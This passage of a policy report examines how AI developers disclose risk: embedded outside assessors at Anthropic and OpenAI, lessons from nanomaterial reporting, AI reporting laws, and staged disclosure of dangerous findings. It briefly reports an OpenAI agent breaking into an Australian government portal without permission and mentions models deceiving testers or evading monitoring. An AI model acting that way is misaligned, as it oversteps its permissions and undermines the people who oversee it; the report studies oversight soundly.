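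Transluce's agreement with OpenAI has the most damaging restriction for early oversight. OpenAI will let Transluce's staff study at least one internal-only model, but they may publish results only about released models. The complete findings will go to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which Transluce describes as independent but which belongs to OpenAI's parent organisation. If Transluce found something alarming in an unreleased model, the committee would learn of it but the public would not, even though embedded assessors are supposed to open this stage of development to outside scrutiny.

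### How far the companies have kept their pledges

None of the three arrangements gave assessors employee-level access. METR's pilot came before the September pledges, and its eleven weeks at Anthropic also began before them. On 15 October, two weeks before the acceleration study ended, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. METR is to publish the results of this later work, so it will be a fairer test of Amodei's promise than the study already published.

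OpenAI signed its agreements after Altman's pledge, and Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to employee-level access. Transluce's staff can request more access as they work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, welcomes the agreements and thinks OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners for valuable work. But he considers Altman's commitment unmet and worries that OpenAI is retreating from it. He also reports that former safety researchers at OpenAI find the conditions unacceptable and that others have criticised the limits on access.

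OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase and as fulfilling a different promise, made in the White House accord, to work with independent auditors or evaluators. It says assessors receive what their task requires from "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data, unfinished versions of models and conversations with the people responsible for them. This access is a reasonable answer to the criticism that the assessments are for show. OpenAI does not address the complaint about Altman's pledge, which is not mentioned in its announcement. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with broader and deeper access in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

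Access is only one criterion for judging an assessment. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets out the minimum conditions under which evaluators should operate, and Transluce will use it to document its own terms. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo warns that embedded assessors may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

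The arrangements give assessors fairly good control over their conclusions. The companies in METR's pilot had no right to approve the public report, although some had that right under earlier agreements. They saw a draft one week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions. METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions at Anthropic. Transluce has editorial control of its report at OpenAI, within the restrictions on what it may include.

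Openness about the terms has improved over the year. In the spring, METR used its own judgment about which redactions to mention. By the autumn, it could publish a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Transluce's promise to list refused requests goes further, because a refusal can hide a problem before an assessor has seen any evidence to redact.

Assessors' resources vary a good deal. Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, or up to two years of one person's work, about four times as much as METR put into the acceleration study. Even if the team started on the day of the announcement, it would not finish before mid-March 2027.

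The biggest weakness of these arrangements is that the assessors have no authority. Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee, but no further. In banking, which Amodei cited as a precedent, supervisors work for the state and a bank cannot remove them. Gyges makes this objection to METR's role at Anthropic, which can revoke any authority it grants.

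### How the need for future access weakens an assessor

METR acknowledged in its report on the pilot that it depends on good relations with AI companies, and that this affected both the rules it offered them, including the silent exit, and its decisions during the pilot. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because it judged them "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite conspicuous comparisons between companies.

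Omitting these claims may matter little, since any careful author drops claims that are hard to defend and beside the point. The lack of comparisons could matter more. Companies disclose partly to avoid being seen as the worst, and a report that avoids ranking them reduces that pressure. A customer or legislator who read it would learn that the industry had a problem, but not which company had done the least about it.

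An assessor that hopes to return has to weigh each criticism against the assessments it might lose. Grave findings are worth that risk and trivial ones won't offend anybody, so the pressure to stay silent is greatest on findings of middling importance, where silence does the public some harm but is easy to justify. METR's record fits this pattern, since it has published serious criticism of Anthropic and the claims it admits to holding back were minor.

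Gyges is harsher, arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic to check it at all. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Accountants who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally have to step aside. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff for the job.

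These are good reasons for stricter rules on conflicts of interest, but METR has not acted as if it were beholden to the companies. In May METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. Three months later Anthropic gave METR access for its longest and most intrusive assessment yet. METR also does not need the companies' money. In August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

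METR needs the companies' data, and it warned in the Anthropic report that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Publishing that warning gives METR some protection, because if a company later shut it out, people would suspect that its criticism was the reason. The September pledges also help. A company that has promised the public an independent assessor needs one that people believe, which gives the few organisations with a good reputation some bargaining power. That power will shrink if companies can choose among many assessors and some are more accommodating.

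### From access to evidence

Placing an assessor inside an AI company informs the public only if the assessor can work out what the records mean, the company lets enough of the evidence be made public, and readers can judge the result. In its study at Anthropic, METR was able to interpret the records, though with a lot of uncertainty, but Anthropic kept much of the evidence private.

Cotra described this difficulty six weeks before that study came out, in a personal essay titled *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature because auditors need clear claims to check and settled methods for checking them. In her view, AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are too vague to audit, and scientists have no agreed way to measure the danger. She wants assessors to work more like scientists, forming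 hypotheses about risk, looking for evidence in inventive ways and publishing as much of it as they can.

She gives three reasons for publishing the evidence as well as the verdict. Companies find it legally and socially awkward to share details with competitors in private, so they learn about one another's safety methods largely from public documents. Scientists outside the industry, who would gain less than employees from faster AI development, could help set standards. Readers could also judge the assessors, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

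Apollo's principles start from the developer safety claims that Cotra finds too vague. Apollo wants assessors to verify or falsify these claims and report the results publicly, and its agreement with OpenAI follows this design. The two approaches overlap, because a developer that has to state that its training did not reward subversion has made a claim that someone could disprove, which is an improvement on general assurances. But readers would learn little from a finding that the claim holds if they could not see how hard Apollo had tried to disprove it or how much of the training it had examined.

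Cotra's example of good practice is METR's August 2026 report on an incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR did not publish everything, but Cotra thinks a careful reader of the report can interpret the events about as well as she can. Readers of the Anthropic study are not in that position, probably because a study of how fast a company is progressing contains many facts its competitors would like to have, while an accident investigation is mostly about what went wrong.

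The new assessments at OpenAI fall somewhere in between. Evidence that a model deceived its testers would not help a rival train a better one, so OpenAI will have a weaker case for removing it than Anthropic had for removing its research metrics. OpenAI could still object that disclosing details of its monitoring would help a model or an attacker evade it. If most of the evidence is still missing from the reports, commercial secrecy will be a much less convincing explanation.

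It may be better to show evidence about the pace of progress to a government in confidence than to publish it, since competitors would read it too. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see METR's full report on Anthropic, and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena the company's information. A subpoena would not require Anthropic's goodwill, which METR's access depended on.

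## Reporting to government: from nanomaterials to AI laws

Governments can make reporting compulsory rather than depend on companies' goodwill. Several governments first asked firms to report voluntarily on nanomaterials, which were already in sunscreens, paints and clothing. The firms knew far more than regulators about what they were making and in what quantities. The results of these requests are the closest historical test of whether firms will volunteer proprietary information about a new technology.

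### Asking firms to volunteer

Britain launched a voluntary reporting scheme for nanomaterials in September 2006. By May 2008 it had received nine submissions, seven from industry and two from academia, with none in the latest quarter (Bergeson, 2008, *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*). The government then paid for a telephone survey of companies and researchers, and offered advice or a site visit to anyone willing to report. By December the total had reached 11 submissions.

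The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opened its Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program in January 2008. The basic part asked firms for information they already had about their materials' properties, uses, hazards and safety precautions, and an in-depth part asked them to sponsor new tests. EPA's *Supporting Statement for an Information Collection Request (ICR)* (2007) forecast that 180 of about 600 eligible firms would take part over three years and report on 240 materials, 144 of them in the first year. It estimated that each report would take about 154 hours and cost the firm about $8,300. EPA conceded that the participation forecast might be too high, but it worked hard to meet it, approaching more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations.

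By 8 December 2008, 29 companies and associations had reported on 123 materials, according to EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009). These totals were fairly close to the first-year forecast for materials but not for firms. In August 2008, Richard Denison, a scientist at the campaigning organisation Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), had pointed out that one company accounted for 63 of the first 90 or so materials.

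EPA compared the submissions with two catalogues, one of nanomaterials for sale and one of consumer products, to find out what it was missing. Firms had left out about 90 percent of the different nanomaterials that were probably on the market, and nearly two-thirds of the chemicals those materials were based on. Very few submissions included studies of toxicity or of what happens to a material in the environment.

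EPA still considered the programme successful at its halfway point. In less than a year, it had obtained data it would not otherwise have had and learned what precautions firms were taking. It had also found several firms that needed to file legal notices for their carbon nanotubes and fullerenes, two kinds of carbon nanomaterial.

In *Nano Confessions*, Denison argued that EPA had all but conceded in the same report that compulsory reporting and testing were needed. On the in-depth programme, EPA wrote that four companies had committed to support further testing, while Denison said they were only willing to discuss it. EPA's plans support Denison's account, since its next step was to discuss the design of a test programme with the four companies. EPA also concluded that most companies "are not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials".

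EPA could fairly claim to have learned something, because it had started with so little information. But the participating firms had volunteered, so their reports were a poor guide to the other 90 percent of materials. EPA also could not tell whether each participant had reported everything it made. Participation hardly grew afterwards. In 2010 GAO, Congress's audit office, put the total at 31 companies and 132 materials.

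### Why firms stayed away

Firms could claim their submissions as confidential business information, which the law lets a company give to a regulator but keep from the public. By 5 August 2008, EPA had submissions from 20 companies and was withholding those of 13 because the companies had claimed confidentiality, according to Denison's *Tired of Waiting*. The seven published submissions covered 81 materials, so the public could learn something about most of the materials reported, but they too had large parts marked confidential. Some companies even claimed confidentiality for information on health and environmental effects, although the law did not allow this for studies of those effects. Two later participants kept their names secret, according to the list in EDF's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data*.

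Confidentiality kept a firm's information from its competitors but not from EPA. WilmerHale's *US EPA Asks Nanomaterial Firms to Submit Hazard and Exposure Data*, a law firm's advice to clients, warned that a submission might reveal that a firm had broken the law, for instance by making a new chemical without giving notice. Firms had asked EPA to promise lighter penalties for violations revealed this way, and EPA had refused. The warning was realistic, since EPA later counted finding missing notices among the programme's successes.

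WilmerHale also saw a collective action problem. If too few firms took part, EPA might make reporting compulsory, so the industry as a whole had a reason to cooperate. But each firm bore the risks of its own submission and would share the benefit of other firms' submissions. Firms faced no immediate penalty for staying silent, so nothing triggered the unravelling that economists' models predict.

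### What worked better

*Information Gathering Schemes on Nanomaterials* (2011), published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, compares nine national surveys. It lists response rates as low or very low in Australia, Britain, Germany, Ireland and the United States, and moderate in Denmark. The Czech Republic and Japan's economy ministry reported rates above 80 percent. Japan's health ministry, which ran the ninth survey, gave no figure.

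The Czech survey had legal force because workplaces had to communicate with the public health authorities. Some of the information was still incomplete, and the authorities may have missed workplaces that were not on their list. Japan's economy ministry credited its response rate to consulting companies while it drafted its survey. It asked about a short list of materials, sent the questions to individual companies, and received 31 replies.

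Countries gave the OECD similar practical advice. They recommended a short, clear form and someone to answer questions about it. They said two to four months was long enough to reply, provided the survey did not run through the summer holidays. When asked what it would change, the United States said it would make reporting compulsory.

Even a few reports could be useful. British officials told the OECD that the reports they received had taught them enough to conclude that nanoscale cerium oxide posed no threat to health or the environment, and to respond to specific risks from carbon nanotubes. This is encouraging for AI, where a regulator can easily list the leading developers and would need only a few good reports. But with so few developers, one refusal could leave a large gap.

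### Compulsory reporting in France and the United States

In 2013, France began requiring anyone who makes, imports or distributes more than 100 grams of a nanomaterial a year to report it to a national register. The register had received 52,000 reports by 2017, according to *Nanomaterials* (2020), a review by ANSES, the French health and safety agency that runs the register. The reports showed that France produced or imported more than 400,000 tonnes of nanomaterials a year.

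The law had got firms to report, but much of the information they submitted was poor. ANSES found that 90 percent of the data describing the materials, such as their size and surface charge, were unusable. Only 10 percent of the reports gave correct information on how firms used them. ANSES blamed much of this on the leeway the government had initially given firms to make reporting easier. It wanted to end these exemptions and consider a system for checking what firms submitted. Strict confidentiality rules also hid much of the information about the identity of substances, and some public health bodies could not access the register.

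The United States took much longer. In November 2005 an advisory committee urged EPA to run a short voluntary programme and develop compulsory rules at the same time. EPA ran the voluntary programme first. In 2010 it told GAO that it would propose a reporting rule that December, but it did not do so until April 2015. It issued the final rule in January 2017. The first reports were due in August 2018 (*EPA Issues Final Guidance on Nanotechnology Reporting Rule*, a note from the law firm Wiley), almost thirteen years after the committee's advice.

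In *At last*, Denison and McCormick (2017) blame opposition from industry and other parts of the federal government. Meanwhile, the market kept growing. Hansen, Maynard and colleagues report in *Nanotechnology* that one inventory of consumer products said to contain nanomaterials listed 212 in March 2006 and 1,317 five years later.

The American rule requires firms to report a material's chemical identity, the amount produced, how they make and process it, how people or the environment might be exposed to it, and any existing data on its effects. Firms must file one report for each existing form of a material and one for each new form before production starts (EPA 2017). They do not have to carry out new tests. A firm that has filed a notice for a new nanomaterial since 2005 does not have to report on it again, and Denison and McCormick worry that EPA will therefore miss anything the firm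 has learned after filing.

EPA had meanwhile got better results from an older American law that required firms to notify the agency before making a wholly new chemical, which included some nanomaterials. Between 2005 and 2010, EPA received more than 90 such notices for nanomaterials. It could respond by limiting a material's uses, requiring protective equipment or ordering tests. Through the voluntary programme, EPA mostly learned about materials that firms were already making.

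### Three sets of rules for frontier AI

After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's 2024 AI safety bill, he asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended that the state "trust but verify". It cited tobacco and oil companies, which had known about the harms of their products long before the public did. It called for developers to publish more about their safety practices, for outsiders to check this information, and for a system for reporting harmful incidents, as other industries have. California passed a new law, SB 53, three months later. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which the legislature then amended to resemble California's law more closely.

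The European Union regulates the same companies through its AI Act, which sets general duties that are binding. A code of practice published in July 2025 describes in detail how developers can meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that declines, as Meta did, has to show in another way that it complies with the Act.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended | European Union: AI Act and code |
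|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers above the same revenue threshold | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
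| To whom | The public and the state's Office of Emergency Services | The public and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

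SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must explain the redactions as far as it can and keep the full text for five years. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

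The most unusual clause requires a large developer to send the Office of Emergency Services, every three months, a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. This improves on rules that apply only at release. But the developer can propose a different reasonable schedule, and it decides how thorough the assessment is and how to summarise it. The public does not see the summaries. The office that receives them mainly coordinates the state's response to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes.

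New York gives the job to a financial regulator, which has more experience supervising companies. Large developers must file a statement identifying themselves and their owners, so the new office will at least have a list of the companies it oversees. As in California, only the attorney general can sue over a missing or false report.

The EU's regulator is supposed to learn the most before a release. A company that has signed the code gives the AI Office a full report on a model, including its risk assessment and safeguards, normally before putting the model on the market. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential, and the public receives at most a summary. The regulator therefore gets detailed evidence that competitors don't, which is what a government should want, judging by models of AI races. But a report delivered just before release comes months too late to affect decisions about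 training or internal use.

The penalties also differ greatly. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine for one violation is $1 million in California, or 0.005 percent of revenue, and $600 million in the EU. The California fine alone would not deter such a company, although a state lawsuit might still embarrass it.

### Which incidents count

The deadlines apply only to certain incidents. California's SB 53 covers catastrophic harm, injuries or deaths caused by stolen model weights or a loss of control, and models deceiving their developers to escape monitoring in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. When OpenAI's agent broke into the Australian Medicare portal in June 2026, nobody was physically injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The law would probably not have covered the breach unless it also involved such deception.

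If a broader definition had covered the breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks before it emailed the Australian agency. California's deadline runs from the developer's discovery of an incident, and OpenAI had a record of the breach by 12 August. A 72-hour rule would have made the deadline 15 August. Only a rule requiring developers to monitor their agents promptly could have shortened the delay before OpenAI knew of the breach. The report would also have gone to officials in California, who would have had to pass it on to Australia.

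A narrow definition of a reportable incident can help a regulator avoid being flooded with trivial reports. The French register received tens of thousands of poor-quality reports, and a small state office could easily miss a serious AI incident among hundreds of trivial ones. But serious harm from frontier AI is still rare, so a regulator that hears only about disasters will hear very little, and it would learn more if companies also reported near misses. One compromise would be to require immediate reports of serious incidents and a short periodic list of the rest, including every case in which an internal agent entered an outside system without permission.

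### The threat of federal pre-emption

State laws are vulnerable because Congress can override them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for a single national framework to replace conflicting state rules.

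An executive order cannot repeal a state law. That takes an Act of Congress or a successful lawsuit. But uncertainty about a law's future may weaken it while it is still in force, because a state may hesitate to fund an office that could soon lose its purpose.

AI companies reasonably object to following many different state laws, though New York reduced the problem by copying much of California's SB 53. SB 53 also lets California accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal standard. A federal law with similar duties could improve on both state laws, since national security agencies are better placed than a state emergency office to judge a report about a dangerous model. A federal law that cancelled the state duties without replacing them would leave American regulators relying again on voluntary reporting, which failed with nanomaterials.

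### The jurisdiction loop

In their study of how regulation treats internal deployment, Kwon and Casper identify a circular problem that can defeat a reporting law. A regulator needs information about an internal model to show that the law covers it, but can demand that information only if the law covers the model.

The EU's AI Act rules apply mainly to models that a developer places on the market. An introductory passage of the Act suggests that they do not cover a model used purely for internal processes, provided that those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and that the use does not affect people's rights. The AI Office would need to know what a company was using a research model for to tell whether it met these conditions. If the model wrote much of the code for the company's next product, the company and the AI Office might well disagree about whether its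 use was purely internal.

California's SB 53 avoids part of this problem because it covers models above the computing threshold whether or not the developer releases them. But it does not require developers to tell the state when a training run crosses that threshold. The state already knows that OpenAI and Anthropic are covered, but it may not know about a new company that quietly trains a large model, or about a large developer's newest internal model.

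EPA faced a similar loop with chemicals. To order a firm to test a chemical, it generally had to show either that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that firms made it in large quantities with substantial exposure. GAO expected this to cause trouble with nanomaterials, because little was known about their risks and firms made many of them in small amounts. For those made in small amounts, EPA generally needed evidence of risk before it could order the tests that would provide it. EPA had also approved at least one pesticide without knowing that it contained a nanomaterial, because applicants did not have to say so.

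### Proposals for reporting internal deployment

Lawmakers can break the loop by tying the duty to a fact that the developer knows early and that does not depend on how it will use the model, usually the amount of computing power. The AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass the threshold. Developers plan their computing power in advance, so they can often know before training ends that a model will pass it. It is less clear whether the duty covers a model that the company never intends to sell.

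The United States briefly had a broader requirement. President Biden's October 2023 executive order told companies to report planned and current training runs above 10²⁶ operations, how they protected the resulting models from theft, and the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and capacity. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to collect these reports every quarter. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finalized the rule.

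The reports on computing clusters would have been a valuable check on the developers. EPA could estimate that it was missing 90 percent of nanomaterials only because sellers advertised them and other organisations had catalogued them. No such catalogue exists for internal AI models. If the owners of data centres reported who was using very large amounts of computing power, a regulator could compare their reports with the developers' and ask about any training run that was missing. This comparison would work less well for a developer that owned its data centres, or for one that made a smaller model much more capable through better methods.

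A threshold based on training also misses changes in use. A company could give an existing model wider permissions, or let it run for days instead of hours, without training anything new. Charnock and colleagues' list of disclosures is better suited to tracking such changes because it covers how long internal models run without human steering and how much of their work experts review. A regulator could ask for those figures every quarter, and sooner after a large change.

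The French experience suggests that such a form should be short and precise. If one company counted an agent's running time from its last human instruction and another from its last human review, their figures would not be comparable. The regulator should settle such definitions with the developers beforehand, as Japan's economy ministry did with its survey, and then inspect some of the underlying records. It should decide in advance how to treat a company whose report reveals a past mistake. Leniency for prompt reporting would reduce the fear that WilmerHale described, but it should not extend to a company that hid the mistake or failed to correct it.

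Under these proposals, a central file on every frontier developer's unreleased models would be an attractive target for spies. Detailed forms also take up safety staff's time, and a company might come to treat a completed form as proof that its model was safe. These are reasons not to collect everything, but developers could report a few figures about internal models without disclosing the weights or training methods.

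### How well developers report

Most of the evidence on developers' reporting concerns what they tell the public. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and Midjourney, an image-generation company, each scored 14. Companies under much the same laws therefore differed greatly in what they chose to publish.

Promises to government have not produced much more consistency. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made in 2023. The average score was little more than half of the available points, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent. The study relied on public evidence, so a company with excellent security that said nothing about it would have scored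 badly. A low score therefore means that outsiders could not tell whether a company had kept its promise, but it does not prove that the company broke it.

Both studies cover a period before SB 53 took effect, so they cannot show whether compulsory reporting works better. An official who receives only a developer's summary could miss important doubts. Readers of the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report missed such doubts until METR compared it with the private version. SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but officials would need to compare a summary with the full assessment to enforce this.

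The public will be able to check even less. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Readers may learn how many incidents there were, but not which developers had them.

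## Staged disclosure: informing wider circles in steps

Reporting laws usually give a regulator the details and the public a summary. Staged disclosure passes information or a model to more groups, each wider than the last, on a timetable that leaves time between steps to learn and prepare. It is meant to let people who can reduce a danger hear of it before people who might exploit it.

Anyone designing a staged disclosure has to settle four things:

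- which circles there are and the order in which they learn, usually the developer, the government, affected firms, researchers and then the public
- what each circle receives, from a bare warning to the full method or the model itself
- how long each circle waits
- who decides when to move on

### The H5N1 influenza papers

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each produced a bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers use as stand-ins for people. Natural H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. The teams submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. The US government, which had helped pay for the research, asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the papers.

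In December 2011 the board advised the journals to publish the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It wanted scientists and health officials who needed the details to get them privately. The board had no power to stop publication, but the journals waited while officials tried to design a private channel.

In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together influenza and public health experts, who concluded that nobody could quickly set up a channel for sharing the two full papers only with qualified scientists. Someone would have had to decide which scientists in which countries qualified. The experts thought it would be better to publish both in full after a further delay.

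On 30 March the board reversed itself, voting unanimously for Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. By then Fouchier had made clear that his virus was less deadly to ferrets than press reports had suggested. Board members had also heard that the details might help countries spot dangerous changes in wild viruses. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

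The delay of about half a year therefore improved understanding of the danger. It also gave the government time to issue a policy, the day before the board's vote, requiring agencies to look for such research among the projects they funded. This was sensible because the board had seen the work only after the teams had finished it, and Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in September 2011.

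### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI staged the release of a whole model, GPT-2, in 2019. GPT-2 could continue a text for several fairly coherent paragraphs, which was new at the time, and OpenAI worried that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. In February it released the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion on 5 November.

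Between releases of GPT-2, OpenAI watched online forums and gave outside research groups early access to larger versions. In a 2019 report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI reported that people on some forums had discussed misusing the model but showed little technical understanding, and that the discussion had declined by May. It found no strong evidence of actual misuse.

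Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of 10. The average was 6.07 for the version with 355 million parameters, 6.72 for the next size and 6.91 for the largest. The small difference between the last two was a reason to go ahead with the final release. But a team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 percent of the largest version's text, which OpenAI did not consider good enough to rely on alone.

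Watching forums would not have revealed a competent government or criminal group using the model quietly. No one can tell whether the delay prevented misuse or whether few people would have misused GPT-2 anyway. But OpenAI did learn things from each version that were relevant to its decision about releasing the next.

OpenAI made these decisions itself, and it could not stop others from catching up. Two days after the August release, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had studied at Brown University, published their own model with 1.5 billion parameters, built with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI held back its largest version for eleven more weeks, but this could do little to stop anyone who wanted a model of that size from getting one.

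Developers still use the method. In September 2026, OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but at first limit the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic had earlier restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview.

### Protein-design data in tiers

Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen for dangerous orders. In a project that began in 2023, researchers from Microsoft and other organisations found that AI-designed proteins could evade this screening. They first told the makers of the screening software and the US government in confidence. They published the finding in *Science* in October 2025, after the software makers had improved their products, although the improved versions still do not catch everything.

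In the paper, the researchers told the public that the weakness existed and that fixes were available. They left out the sensitive data and code, which they sorted into tiers by hazard level. The Geneva-based International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) controls access. Scientists who want the material apply to IBBIS, which checks their identity, employer and purpose. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. The arrangement allows the restrictions to be relaxed later and another organisation to take over if IBBIS can't continue.

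This is roughly the private channel that officials could not set up for the H5N1 papers. IBBIS is not completely independent, because one of its staff co-wrote the paper and Microsoft provided money to keep the system running. But scientists with a good reason to see the data can ask IBBIS for access, and the researchers no longer decide alone who gets it.

The delay was useful mainly because the researchers could identify the few software makers able to fix the problem and tell them everything without making it public.

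### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

In 2026 AI developers faced a case with far more people to protect. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at each company had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government before publishing and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

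The government had known since the summer, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). In private conversations, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects the government's own, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. The administration asked them to pause the work.

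Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026). The centre's chief technology officer told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, but referred questions about the missing details to the NSA.

The public received a warning on 2 December. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind designed to withstand quantum computers. On the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies stated that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". But in its own notice, the NSA called them "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information,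 according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both notices could be right, since a threat can be serious without being immediate, but readers had no details to help reconcile them.

During the delay, the companies restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. The NSA prepared guidance for operators. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their move to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. Most other organisations could not prepare because they did not know they had a new reason to hurry. An executive order from June had given federal agencies until 2035 to finish the same move, with earlier deadlines for their most important systems.

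The warning quickly prompted Google and the software community Mozilla to speed up their plans. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, brought its target forward from 2029 to 2027. So a few months of secrecy allowed some coordination between the companies and the government, but delayed everyone else's work by a few months. The delay could matter even if nobody can exploit the weaknesses yet, because adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, according to the NSA.

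Withholding the attack methods is easier to defend than withholding the warning, because operators can replace old cryptography without knowing how to attack it, and a replacement already exists. Still, the lack of detail makes it harder for an operator with hundreds of systems to decide which algorithm to replace first.

### A two-week delay for a less urgent finding

Anthropic handled another set of cryptographic results differently. On 16 November it gave outside cryptographers its findings on lattices, the mathematical structures that underlie several of the post-quantum standards. It published the findings two weeks later, and on the same day the cryptographers published the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

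They had used the fortnight to estimate how much computation the new attack would need. Breaking the current standards with it would take vastly more computation than the best existing attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. The attack mattered because it weakened a long-term assumption about security. They advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography, choose the highest security level they could support and make individual schemes easy to replace. Readers could check this assessment against the published mathematics.

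The delay was short, and the people who received the findings early had the skills to evaluate them. Anthropic also had much less reason for secrecy, because the attack did not threaten any system in use. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes other attacks that Anthropic had published in July, which also threatened no system in use. The public therefore gets the best evidence about the least important findings.

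The review group could do similar work on secret findings, but it would need a more formal basis. It lists 21 members from universities, research institutes and industry, who serve in a personal capacity. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reports that the group's website does not explain how it chooses what to review or whether it has any formal authority. An Anthropic employee announced the group but said it was independent of the company.

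The group has also asked AI developers to report what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they put into each. This would make selective disclosure harder, because a failed attack on a widely used algorithm is good news only if readers know that the developer tried hard.

### Who controls the timetable

OpenAI alone decided when to release each version of GPT-2. The government had much more influence in the cryptography case, and VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its warning sooner than the companies had expected. The NSA is considering requiring that it see significant AI-assisted code-breaking results first, according to a Reuters report in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). It may also require security clearances for people in the AI industry who do this kind of sensitive work. OpenAI's Sam Altman accepts that the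 government should decide "who sees what when".

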